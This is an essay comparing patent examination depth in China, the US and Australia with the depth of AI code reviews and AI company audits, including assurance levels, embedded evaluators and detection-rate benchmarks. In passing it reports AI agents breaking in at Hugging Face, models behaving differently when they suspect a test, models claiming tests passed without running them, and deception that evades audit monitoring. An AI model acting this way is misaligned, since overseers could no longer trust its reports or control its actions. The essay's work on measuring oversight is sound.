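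In 2021, the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA) refused invention patent applications far more often than utility model applications. It granted 695,946 invention patents and refused 443,071 applications, or about 39% of those it decided on, according to its *Legal Status of Patent Applications*. It granted 3,119,990 utility models and refused 105,600, or about 3%.

Anyone can ask CNIPA to declare a patent invalid. Wang, in *Utility models*, an article sponsored by a Chinese patent firm, reports that 54% to 60% of invention patents survive such a challenge intact, against 40% to 43% of utility models. Wang describes these figures as shares of claims in the text but refers to decisions in the chart captions. The two measures can differ a great deal. A patent that loses one of its ten claims keeps 90% of them, but a count of decisions would not record it as fully upheld.

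CNIPA first published its own outcome figures in 2020. Yao and Zhang (2020), in *Patent invalidation profile and strategy in China*, give the figures for 2019. Invention patents survived intact 53.8% of the time, lost some claims 14.5% of the time and lost all claims 31.7% of the time. For utility models, the figures were 40.9%, 13.6% and 45.6%. These can't be shares of claims, because a category for partial invalidity makes sense only when counting whole patents or decisions about them. They are probably shares of decisions, in which case a patent attacked by three different challengers would count three times. Chinese law doesn't limit repeat challenges.

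So utility models failed completely about 14 percentage points more often than invention patents. But the gap varies. In Mondaq's *More inventions survived the invalidation in China*, 54% of decisions on utility models and 49% of those on invention patents struck down every claim from 2008 to 2018. For 2016 alone, the figures were 57% and 38%. A change in how CNIPA reviewed the two rights seems unlikely to explain why the gap was 5 points over the whole period but 19 in 2016.

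Invalidation rates also vary by technology. Asia IP's *Is it easier to invalidate a utility model patent than an invention* covers six months of decisions on electrical patents in 2018. Of the 92 examined invention patents, 55 (60%) lost every claim. The rate for utility models across all technologies that year was lower, at 54%.

The ranking reverses in court. RPX, an American company that helps businesses manage patent risk, found that plaintiffs won 68% of Chinese cases over utility models and 54% of cases over invention patents. RPX's *In Chinese Patent Litigation, Plaintiffs Succeed More Often with Utility Model Patents* (2020) does not give the number of cases. Invention patents still had the lowest win rate in RPX's *Patent Plaintiffs in China Succeed Most Often When Asserting Design Patents* (2021). Anyone who takes the survival figures as proof that examination produces sounder patents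 would have to explain why examined patents do worse in court.

### Why neither figure measures examination

A utility model needs less inventiveness than an ordinary patent. China's Supreme People's Court has explained that the difference lies mainly in how many earlier documents count against it and which technical fields they come from. Taken alone, the lower requirement should make utility models harder to defeat, so it can't be the reason they fail more often. But it also draws in smaller inventions. Yu (2026), in *Transnational Ramifications of Elevating the Inventiveness Threshold for Chinese Utility Model Patents*, describes the system as serving improvements too modest for an ordinary patent.

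Owners also choose which right to seek. A firm with a new battery chemistry will want 20 years of protection, and couldn't get a utility model anyway because they don't cover materials. A firm with a new bracket that will be out of date in three years may prefer whichever right is granted soonest. CNIPA's *Patent Grants for Invention and Utility Model by Sections of IPC (2025)* shows the result. About 40% of utility models fall in the section for industrial operations and transport, against 18% of invention patents. Chemistry and metallurgy account for 10% of invention patents but only 3% of utility models.

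The survival figures describe only the tiny and unusual group of patents that are challenged. In its annual report for 2024, CNIPA counted 1,837 requests to invalidate invention patents and 3,887 to invalidate utility models. It granted about 1,045,000 invention patents and 2,010,000 utility models that year, so each kind drew roughly two requests per thousand new grants. Many of these requests come from companies responding to lawsuits against them.

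Differences in which patents get challenged could produce the entire gap. Suppose examination has no effect, and the office grants 10,000 invention patents and 10,000 utility models, with 2,000 flawed in each group. Competitors challenge 100 of each, and the tribunal always rules correctly. Invention patents tend to protect valuable products, so companies that are sued over them challenge many sound ones, and 46 of the 100 challenged are flawed. A utility model is seldom worth challenging unless the challenger already has an old catalogue showing the same thing, so 59 of those 100 are flawed. The tribunal therefore upholds 54% of the challenged invention patents and 41% of the challenged utility models. These rates match the rounded official Chinese figures for 2019, even though examination has no effect in this example.

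Now suppose examination works well and stops half of the flawed invention patents, so that only 1,000 get through. That is still plenty for competitors to choose from, so they could again challenge 46 flawed patents and 54 sound ones. The tribunal would again uphold 54%, even though examination had kept 1,000 flawed patents off the register.

Comparisons between countries have the same problem. In cases from 2014 to 2016, the invalidity rate for invention patents in China was about 55%, while comparable rates were 73% in Germany and 84% in the United States. All three countries examine these patents. The rates more likely differ because different patents reach the tribunals and some tribunals are stricter than because German and American examiners are much worse or some counts treat partial invalidity differently. The German figure covers only patents that reached a tribunal, so it does not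 mean that three quarters of all German patents are bad.

RPX's win rates are also affected by selection. The owner of a utility model normally needs an official evaluation report before suing, and an owner who gets a bad report may never appear in the statistics. A plaintiff must also prove infringement, which is separate from validity and probably easier to prove for the visible structure of a product than for a method that a competitor uses inside its factory.

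A company that compared approvals from deep AI reviews with those from shallow ones would face the same problems. It would send riskier code to the deep reviewer and probably hold that code to stricter rules. It would also hear mostly about failures that customers notice, such as a wrong refund, which brings a complaint within a month. A badly secured log file may go unnoticed for years.

### One invention, two reviews

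Much of the selection problem disappears when the same invention goes through both systems. Chinese law lets an applicant file for a utility model and an invention patent on the same day. The utility model usually issues first, and the applicant gives it up if the examiner later allows the invention patent.

Sun Xixian applied for both a utility model and an invention patent on a plant box with a raised hole in its base. He got the utility model, but an examiner refused the invention application because the box was neither new nor inventive, and Sun's appeals all failed. He still had the utility model and used it to sue a landscaping company. The first court awarded him 60,000 yuan, according to Wininger's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Rules Utility Model Patent Unenforceable if Corresponding Invention*.

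The Supreme People's Court reversed that judgment in December 2020. It reasoned that the lower standard for utility models did not help this one, because the examiner had needed only one earlier document, from the same technical field, to reject the main claim. CNIPA had also reviewed the utility model itself in 2018 and found its claims deficient.

The same office had therefore approved the box after a brief check and rejected it after a thorough one. The refusal did not automatically cancel the approval, which stayed in force until it expired. A software company could make the same mistake if a deep AI review blocks a change that a shallow review has already approved elsewhere, such as in another team's copy of the code, and nobody connects the two records.

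A researcher could use Chinese same-day filings to estimate the rate of bad utility models, which one case cannot show, by counting how many twin applications examiners refused for every 1,000 utility models that had one. This would overstate the rate, because some twins would have failed only under the stricter test for inventions. People who file twice may also have different inventions from people who file once. It would still be a far better measure than survival rates, since every invention counted would have had both reviews.

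Gaétan de Rassenfosse, Adam Jaffe and colleagues applied a similar idea to examined patents in *Low-Quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder*. They studied inventions that applicants had submitted to more than one of the world's five largest patent offices. They used the offices' disagreements to separate bad patents granted because an office's standard was low from those granted because an office failed to apply its own standard. They estimated that, at each office, fewer than 10% of granted patents fell below the office's own standard.

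That result is much more favorable than those from the German and American tribunals. Critics of patent offices should take it seriously, because applicants rather than competitors decided which inventions went into the sample. But comparing offices can't reveal an error they all share. If no office's search covers products on sale, as none covered i4i's S4 program, five offices can agree on a patent and all be wrong. Agreement among several AI reviewers likewise can't reveal an error they all share.

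### What happened when China looked harder

China has deepened its check of utility models in stages, and Yu describes an early stage that achieved very little. From 2010 examiners were supposed to catch utility models that obviously lacked novelty, but until 2013 they were not allowed to search for earlier technology, so they could reject only what they happened to recognise. Vercel's AI reviewer has a similar limit with flaws that show up only when a program runs, because it cannot run code.

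Since 20 January 2024, examiners have also had to check whether a utility model obviously lacks inventiveness. Grants of utility models fell by 27% in 2025, and CNIPA gave no official reason. The National Law Review's *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (2026) mentions the new check as a possible cause, along with a crackdown on "irregular" applications, meaning ones that applicants file in bad faith. Such applications made up about 10% of all filings in 2025.

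Other measures could each reduce the number of weak applications without examiners looking harder. In The National Law Review's *CNIPA January 2026 Press Conference* (2026), CNIPA's deputy director, Rui Wenbiao, lists the new check among many measures. Local governments have been ending their patent subsidies. Nine government departments have told universities and employers not to use patent counts as a main criterion for judging people. The authorities have also acted against dishonest patent agents.

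The yearly figures do not fit a simple story about the new check.

| Year | Utility models granted | Change | Invention patents granted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.12 million | +31% | 0.70 million | +31% |
| 2022 | 2.80 million | −10% | 0.80 million | +15% |
| 2023 | 2.09 million | −25% | 0.92 million | +15% |
| 2024 | 2.01 million | −4% | 1.04 million | +13% |
| 2025 | 1.46 million | −27% | 0.97 million | −7% |

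Utility model grants fell by about 1.66 million between 2021 and 2025, but about 1.03 million of that drop came before the inventiveness check existed. In the check's first year, grants fell by only 4%. A fall in applications doesn't explain that drop, because The National Law Review's *2024 Annual China Filing Statistics Released* (2025) reports that applications rose in 2024. Examiners also seem to have made little use of their new power. According to Asia IP's *Chinese utility model patents*, after nearly a year only a limited share of their notices to applicants raised a lack of inventiveness.

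Invention patents offer a rough control group, since the new check did not apply to them. In the first half of 2025, invention patent grants fell by 28.75%, more than the 21.71% fall for utility models, according to Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *Chinese Invention Patent Grants Down Almost 29% in First Half of 2025*. The figures for those six months suggest that a common cause was reducing grants of both.

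In the second half of the year, by contrast, invention grants rose by about 18% on the same months of 2024, while utility model grants fell by about 32% (calculated by subtracting the half-year figures from the annual totals). So by then something was affecting utility models in particular. It may have been the check, if examiners had started to apply it in earnest. It may equally have been the end of subsidies and the campaign against bad-faith filing, since the worst applications had always been concentrated among utility models.

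Refusals had also changed sharply before any new rule. CNIPA's *Legal Status of Patent Applications* for 2020 shows that the office refused 283,984 utility models in 2019, about 15% of those it decided, but 91,262 in 2020, under 4%, although applications had risen by a third. Either the applications improved greatly in a year or the office became more lenient. Utility models from the two years look alike and have the same legal force, but one from 2019 may well have passed a stricter check.

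A fall in grants can't show that the remaining patents are better, because an office that refused every fourth application at random would also grant fewer. It would help to count the refusals that cited obvious lack of inventiveness, and to have one team of examiners reassess a random sample of utility models from before and after January 2024 without knowing the dates. Until someone does this, the Chinese reform is good evidence that an office can grant fewer patents, but we can infer little from it about what the deeper examination caught.

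### More time, and examination on request

The most convincing evidence that review depth matters comes from the American patent office. Examiners there get less time for each application as they are promoted, and the office expects an examiner near the top of the scale to work almost twice as fast as a beginner. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), by Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman, followed individual examiners through a series of promotions and compared each one's decisions before and after each cut in time.

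After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the extra patents were of below-average quality. The comparison is between each examiner and her earlier self, so the result can't come from careful examiners getting more time than careless ones. Owners also don't choose how deep a review they get, whereas in China they do. Promotion brings experience as well as time pressure, but if examiners granted more because experience had made them better at spotting what deserves a patent, one would expect the extra patents to be good.

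In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019), Frakes and Wasserman then tested Lemley's argument for rational ignorance. Lemley had to assume several of the costs and savings because nobody had measured them. Frakes and Wasserman repeated his comparison with estimates from their data and concluded that extra examination time would save more than it cost, by reducing spending on lawsuits and on arguments between applicants and examiners.

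This reverses Lemley's conclusion for patents, but it doesn't show that deeper review is always worthwhile. The result depends on how expensive American patent lawsuits are. If an engineer can reverse a bug in ten minutes, even a quick extra review may not be worth running, whereas a flaw in refund code may reach thousands of customers before anyone fixes it. The estimates also cover only changes within the range of time that examiners actually get, and examiners probably catch more in the first extra hours than in the last.

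Australia has tried something like Lemley's idea of saving effort for the patents that matter. From 2001 it offered an "innovation patent", which lasted up to eight years and was granted after a check of formalities. The owner could not enforce it until an examiner had reviewed and certified it, and anyone, including a competitor, could request that examination.

Most innovation patents were never examined. *The Economic Impact of Innovation Patents* (2015), a study by the Australian patent office, found that the scheme did little for the small firms it was meant to help, and the government closed it to new applications in August 2021. An unexamined right can worry competitors even though its owner can't yet sue on it. A small manufacturer who found one that seemed to cover her product had to redesign the product, ask for an examination, or carry on and hope the patent would fail if examined.

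## Recording and measuring how deep an AI review went

Two Chinese utility models can look identical even though one of them passed a much stricter check. The same can be true of two AI approvals. The problem is easier to avoid with AI, because the software that runs an AI reviewer can log almost everything the reviewer opens and runs.

### What a review record holds

Anyone relying on an approval wants to know which flaws the review could have caught, and that depends heavily on what the reviewer could see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reports what it saw when it reviews the AI developer Anthropic's reports on its own risks. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private evidence behind it, including a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's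 report.

A record should also list what the reviewer asked for and didn't get. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce promises to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

The rest of the record covers the work itself. It should separate what the reviewer ran from what it only read, because a reader predicts what a program will do and a run shows it. It should name the model and keep its instructions, since the same model told to look for security holes is in effect a different reviewer. It should give the number of separate passes and the computation used, and show how independent the reviewer was of the author. Finally, it should list what nobody looked at. For the two-hour review of the payment company's retry code, the record might look like this:

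| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Retries of failed card charges; 140 changed lines in 3 files; a code identifying the exact version |
| Could see | Whole codebase, existing tests, the card processor's test system |
| Asked for and refused | Last month's live payment logs, because they contain customer data |
| Checked | All 140 lines; 9 of the 14 places that use the retry code |
| Ran | The build, 212 existing tests, 18 trials with declined cards, 6 with dropped connections |
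| Only read | Refund code that shares a function with the retry code |
| Effort | 2 passes, each from a fresh start; 124 minutes, 85 of them waiting for builds and tests; 1.9 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) |
| Model and instructions | Model name and version; payment-review instructions, version 12 |
| Independence | Another developer's model wrote the change; the reviewer read the author's explanation only on the second pass |
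| Not examined | 5 places that use the retry code; heavy traffic; currencies without decimals |
| Conditions on approval | None |

If customers complain about double charges, the engineer on call can start with the five places the reviewer skipped. When the card processor updates its interface, the company can search for every approval that relied on the old test system. The record for the 30-second refund review would be much emptier, with nothing under "Ran".

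The software around the reviewer should fill in as much of the review record as it can from its own logs, because a model can write "all tests pass" without having run them. It can also work out part of the "not examined" entry by comparing the files the reviewer opened with the files the change affects. That entry will never be complete, because nobody can list a danger they didn't think of.

### Time, tokens and length

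A single number, such as minutes spent, is a poor record of a review's depth. The retry review spent 85 of its 124 minutes waiting, and a faster machine would have shortened it without making it shallower. Token counts have a similar weakness, because a model that repeatedly goes over one function can use more tokens than a better model that spots the problem at once. The length of the written report is an even worse measure, because a model can easily turn three checks into four pages.

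Effort is more informative when comparing reviews by the same reviewer. Examination time was informative in Frakes and Wasserman's study because they compared each patent examiner with her earlier self. A company could likewise compare a long and a short run of one model, with the same instructions, on similar changes. It would learn little from comparing the token counts of two different models.

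Even then, the company would need some measure of what the longer run achieved. The best measure is the detection rate, because it determines how many flawed changes get approved. If the company has measured how often different kinds of review catch flaws, it can use the record of how a review went to look up the rate for that kind.

### Planting known flaws

One way to measure review depth is to plant flaws. The payment company could copy 60 sound changes, put one serious flaw in each copy, and send the copies to the reviewer among its ordinary work, blocking them from going live. A flaw counts as found only if the reviewer points to the right place and gives the right reason. The company should also include unaltered changes and count the false alarms, since a reviewer that reports every conceivable problem in every change could find all 60 flaws and still be useless.

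Even if the reviewer finds all 60 flaws, its miss rate may be well above zero. If it misses a share *m* of such flaws, and each result is independent, its chance of finding all 60 is (1 − *m*)⁶⁰. That chance is about 30% with a miss rate of 2%, and 5% with a miss rate of 4.9%. A perfect score therefore lets the company say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than about 5%.

If an AI reviewer finds every planted flaw, dividing three by the number planted gives an approximate upper bound on its miss rate, at 95% confidence. This shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would take about 300 planted flaws, all of them found.

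If the reviewer found 48 of the 60 flaws, the best estimate of its detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% range of roughly 68% to 88%. The range is much wider for any one kind of flaw. If the 60 were ten flaws of each of six kinds, and the reviewer found them all, its miss rate for one kind, such as rounding errors, could still be as high as 26%.

These margins cover only bad luck in the sample. A bigger worry is that planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Whoever plants them tends to choose flaws that fit in a line or two, such as a reversed comparison or a missing check. Real flaws have already got past the author and their tests, so many of the obvious ones are gone. Some don't look like mistakes because the code does what the author intended, but the author misread the card processor's rules.

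A model may also recognise a flaw from a public collection of bugs, or notice that it is taking a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) points to joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. If a reviewer tries harder when it suspects it is being tested, its score will overstate how well it normally reviews.

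The error can be large. Suppose the reviewer finds 48 of the 60 planted flaws, or 80%, and 20 real ones in the same code. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the code had about 25 real flaws and about five remain. If the reviewer catches only 40% of real flaws, the code had about 50 and about 30 remain.

The company can get a harder test by restoring old code whose flaws reached customers before anyone fixed them. Scores on this test are probably too low, at least for a reviewer like the one that approved the code, because the test includes only flaws that such a reviewer missed. A sensible company would run both tests and treat the score on planted flaws as optimistic.

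### Levels in accounting and product security

Planting faults for auditors to find works less well for audits of AI companies. Researchers can train a fault into a model, but a company can't easily plant a secret training run or a habit of cutting corners. Auditors tend to describe depth with named levels instead, as other professions have done for much longer.

Accountants distinguish reasonable from limited assurance. For a company's annual accounts they normally give reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. They test samples of transactions, get confirmation from banks and other outsiders, and state an opinion that the accounts are fairly presented. For quarterly accounts they often give only limited assurance. They mostly question managers and look for unusual figures, and they conclude that nothing came to their attention suggesting the accounts are wrong.

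The difference in wording is useful because "we found nothing" is only as reliable as the search behind it. A quick AI review that ends in "approved" involves only enough checking for limited assurance, but its conclusion is worded as reasonable assurance. "No problems found in the changed lines; nothing run" would be more accurate and hardly any longer.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems, has seven levels. At the lowest, a laboratory mainly checks that the product's security functions work as its documents describe. At the fourth, it also studies the design and some of the source code and searches for weaknesses that an attacker with modest skills could exploit. The seventh requires a mathematically verified design. Because each level prescribes specific work, two laboratories' results are easier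 to compare than two AI reviews with the same label.

But the levels grade the evaluation, not the product's security. Windows 2000 reached the fourth level in 2002 against requirements that assumed well-behaved users and only casual attempts to break in. Someone who saw only the level could easily have expected protection against determined attackers. An AI approval can mislead people in the same way if they see its grade without its scope.

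### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of whole AI companies. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below. The dates and costs are their estimates from January 2026.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
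| Access | Several versions of one system, used from outside, with some safety filters off; a little internal information; company statements | Part of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff interviews | Inner workings of all models; training data; any system, decision or relevant employee | Tamper-evident logs throughout; model weights (the numbers that make up a model); short-notice inspections |
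| Methods | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited attempts to defeat safeguards; interviews with key staff | Repeating some company tests; extensive attempts to defeat safeguards; checks for hidden abilities and that the audited model is the one in use | Automated monitoring; study of models' internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks, including destructive ones; several teams that share no dependencies; rewards for whistleblowers |
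| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic safeguard failures | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in areas examined; cherry-picked results; basic security failures | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major secret training runs; changes that undo earlier findings | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs |
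| Cannot detect | Abilities that need skilled coaxing; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment | Problems in unsampled areas; long-running concealment; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Very sophisticated deception through compromised monitoring or collusion; compromised hardware supply chains | Entirely new evasion methods; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
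| Cost | $300,000–$600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness | Achievable; early pilots done | Early to mid-2026 | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, auditors mostly believe what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they gather their own evidence but assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they still assume that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues want audits of advanced AI to meet at least AAL-1 and the leading developers to move up to AAL-2 soon.

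### How far the levels fit reviews by AI

Unlike with human reviewers, duration and cost don't show whether an AI review was deep or shallow. An AI reviewer can read in minutes what would take a person weeks, and can repeat the work cheaply.

Access carries over much better. A reviewer that sees only the changed lines is roughly like an AAL-1 auditor who takes the company's word for everything else. One that can search the whole codebase and run the program can check the author's description for itself. The most useful part to copy may be each level's list of what it cannot detect, because readers can check it for the flaw they are worried about.

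The levels also address a problem that affects AI reviewers at least as much as people. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error", which means drawing a conclusion about the whole after examining only a part. An auditor may check a company's best-behaved model and miss a riskier internal one, or check a well-protected public service and miss the poorly guarded model weights behind it. Parts that work on their own can also cause problems in combination. At the payment company, one AI reviewer might approve a change that makes the app retry a failed charge, while another approves a change that makes the server retry it too. Together, the two changes would charge the customer twice.

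Examining one area in greater depth doesn't make up for leaving others unexamined. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of a model, of the systems around it and of the company's decision-making. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most, and testing how a model behaves doesn't protect it from theft. A single grade for depth would not show which of the three an auditor had examined.

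The levels fit AI review worst in their assumptions about the reviewer. They mostly address whether the company might deceive a competent auditor, but an AI reviewer's competence is one of the main things in doubt. The code under review may also contain text written to manipulate the reviewer. AAL-4 requires teams that share no dependencies, which is hard to achieve with AI because five copies of one model share nearly everything. The levels also list kinds of problem without giving a detection rate for any of them. A company could measure those rates for code review by planting flaws, then define its own levels by what reviews at each level catch.

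### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gives the main argument for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo says the problem behind that summer's break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it, however long they ran.

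Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, but it decides what falls within them.

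A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors with very different terms. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining training, testing and internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

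Transluce has six weeks with a few models and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Six weeks is typical of AAL-1, but Transluce will also see transcripts from past training runs and OpenAI's documents arguing that its models are safe, which belong to AAL-2. A reader would learn more from a list of what Transluce can access than from either label.

Assessors also differ in their access to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it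 expects to deepen the relationships over time. Von Arx's complaint is serious for anyone grading depth, because employees often know what an outsider forgot to ask.

Independence is harder to record than access. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, asking that evaluators keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings. The Forum's standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, includes a checklist.

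Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and cannot address an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it plans a larger assessment in early 2027 on terms the two have not yet agreed. It will report its working conditions under AEF-1, and its *Governance* page says that it founded and chairs the Forum behind that standard. A reader should be able to see these facts in the record, though they are not evidence that any finding was softened.

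Publication rights determine how much of a deep review anyone else can check. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo and Transluce can both say publicly how these limits affected their conclusions.

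METR's work on Anthropic's models shows how these limits restrict what a review can conclude. METR (2026) ran a light external review of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and a little information from Anthropic. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but said the tasks were too few and too easy to put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

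With much deeper access that autumn, METR could study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

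METR learned more from the deeper review, but outsiders could check less of the evidence and had to rely more on METR's judgement. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. On 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused because the missing material could speed up other AI developers, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. OpenAI has already agreed to a similar arrangement, under which Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A committee that sees the full findings can check the redactions for people who can't see them, although OpenAI's committee is part of the organisation that controls the company.

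## What deeper AI review catches

The payment company wants a detection rate for each kind of review in its log. Researchers have measured such rates on real software, and even the best AI reviewers they tested missed close to half of the flaws. Extra effort caught more flaws, though for the strongest model most of the gain came from the first increase in effort. A second AI reviewer caught far fewer of the remaining flaws than you would expect from its own detection rate.

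### Reviewing the change that introduced a known bug

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests AI reviewers on bugs that developers later fixed in 11 open-source Python projects. For each bug, it traces the repaired lines back to the pull request that introduced them and gives that pull request to the reviewers. A reviewer gets credit for a bug if at least one of its comments identifies it.

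The test started with 500 bugs and kept 174. An AI model removed bugs that a reader couldn't have inferred from the code, and another filter kept only those that could be traced to a single pull request. The first filter makes the test easier than ordinary work because it removes flaws that depend on outside knowledge, such as a card processor's rules. But the test is also harder in one respect, because every bug in it had already got past the project's own checks.

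Four models each reviewed the pull requests at two depths. In the shallower review, the model read the change once and wrote comments. In the deeper one, it then criticised and revised its own review. The models ran no code in either review. The extra step raised every model's detection rate by 3 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model and on which of three AI judges scored the comments. GPT-5.2, the strongest single-pass reviewer, gained 3 to 6 points, which could be chance.

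The best systems found about 33% of the bugs. GPT-5.2 is well behind today's models, so current reviewers probably do better. The scores are also rough, since one of the AI judges agreed with the majority of three human experts 72% of the time on a sample of 60 comments.

Reviewers did better on more severe bugs. With the extra step, GPT-5.2 found 46% of high-severity bugs and 27% of medium-severity ones. The step helped it most with compatibility bugs, raising its detection rate from 13% to 44%.

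Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8% of the known bugs, though the judges considered 78% of its comments useful. Engineers who worked with it might well be satisfied, since they would see the useful comments but not the missed bugs. Asking engineers whether they like an AI reviewer therefore doesn't measure how well it detects bugs.

Some flaws become visible during a review only after the author answers a question or revises the code. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested AI reviewers on multi-round reviews and found that they consistently missed many of these flaws. Most models also missed noticeably more flaws in TypeScript and C# code, so a detection rate measured on Python may overstate how many flaws a reviewer would catch in a TypeScript payment form.

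### More effort on the same change

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) varied review depth while holding nearly everything else fixed. They used 90 patches (proposed fixes) that AI agents had written for Django, a Python framework for building websites. All 90 passed the tests that normally decide whether such a patch counts as correct. Using stronger tests and a later check of every label, they classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Including correct patches allowed them to count false alarms too.

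The reviewers were three Claude 5.5 models: Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, from most to least expensive. Each could read the whole codebase, run it and write its own tests. Each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks and uses its tools.

| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches caught (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
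|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Low | 18 (33%) | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus | Medium | 29 (53%) | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus | High | 30 (55%) | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet | Low | 19 (35%) | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet | Medium | 22 (40%) | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet | High | 28 (51%) | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku | Low | 12 (22%) | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku | Medium | 20 (36%) | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku | High | 27 (49%) | 4 | 0.8 cents |

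Opus caught 11 more wrong patches at medium effort than at low, at a cost of about 41 cents each. At high effort it caught one more than at medium, for $2.30. Sonnet gained more from the second increase in effort than from the first, and Haiku gained about equally from both. Shen and colleagues registered their plan for Opus before collecting the data, but not for the other two models, so the Opus results are more reliable.

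An approval system that graded reviews by their effort setting would therefore rank a high-effort Opus review above a medium-effort one, though their detection rates barely differ. It would also treat medium-effort reviews by Haiku and Opus as equal, though Haiku caught 36% of the wrong patches and Opus caught 53%.

In 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews, Opus produced no reasoning before its verdict. It approved the patch every time, and six of those patches were wrong. It ran no tests in 23 of the low-effort reviews. A company can detect both signs of a shallow review automatically from the reviewer's logs.

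Even the deeper reviews improve the final result only modestly. In the larger collection these patches came from, about one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests is wrong. If Opus reviewed a set of patches with that error rate at low effort, about one in eight of those it approved would be wrong. At medium or high effort, about one in eleven would be wrong.

The true detection rates may be higher, because the stronger tests may be too strict. They are based on the official fix for each bug. An AI model compared them with the original bug reports and judged that 32 of the 55 wrong patches failed on a requirement that wasn't in the report. A reviewer who approved one of those patches may have been right. Of the other 23, Opus caught 10 (43%) at low effort and 15 (65%) at high effort. The gain is as large as before, but with so few patches it could be due to chance.

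Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that has an AI review every change. That gives them a reason to want AI review to look good, yet they conclude that no setting they tested is a strong safeguard.

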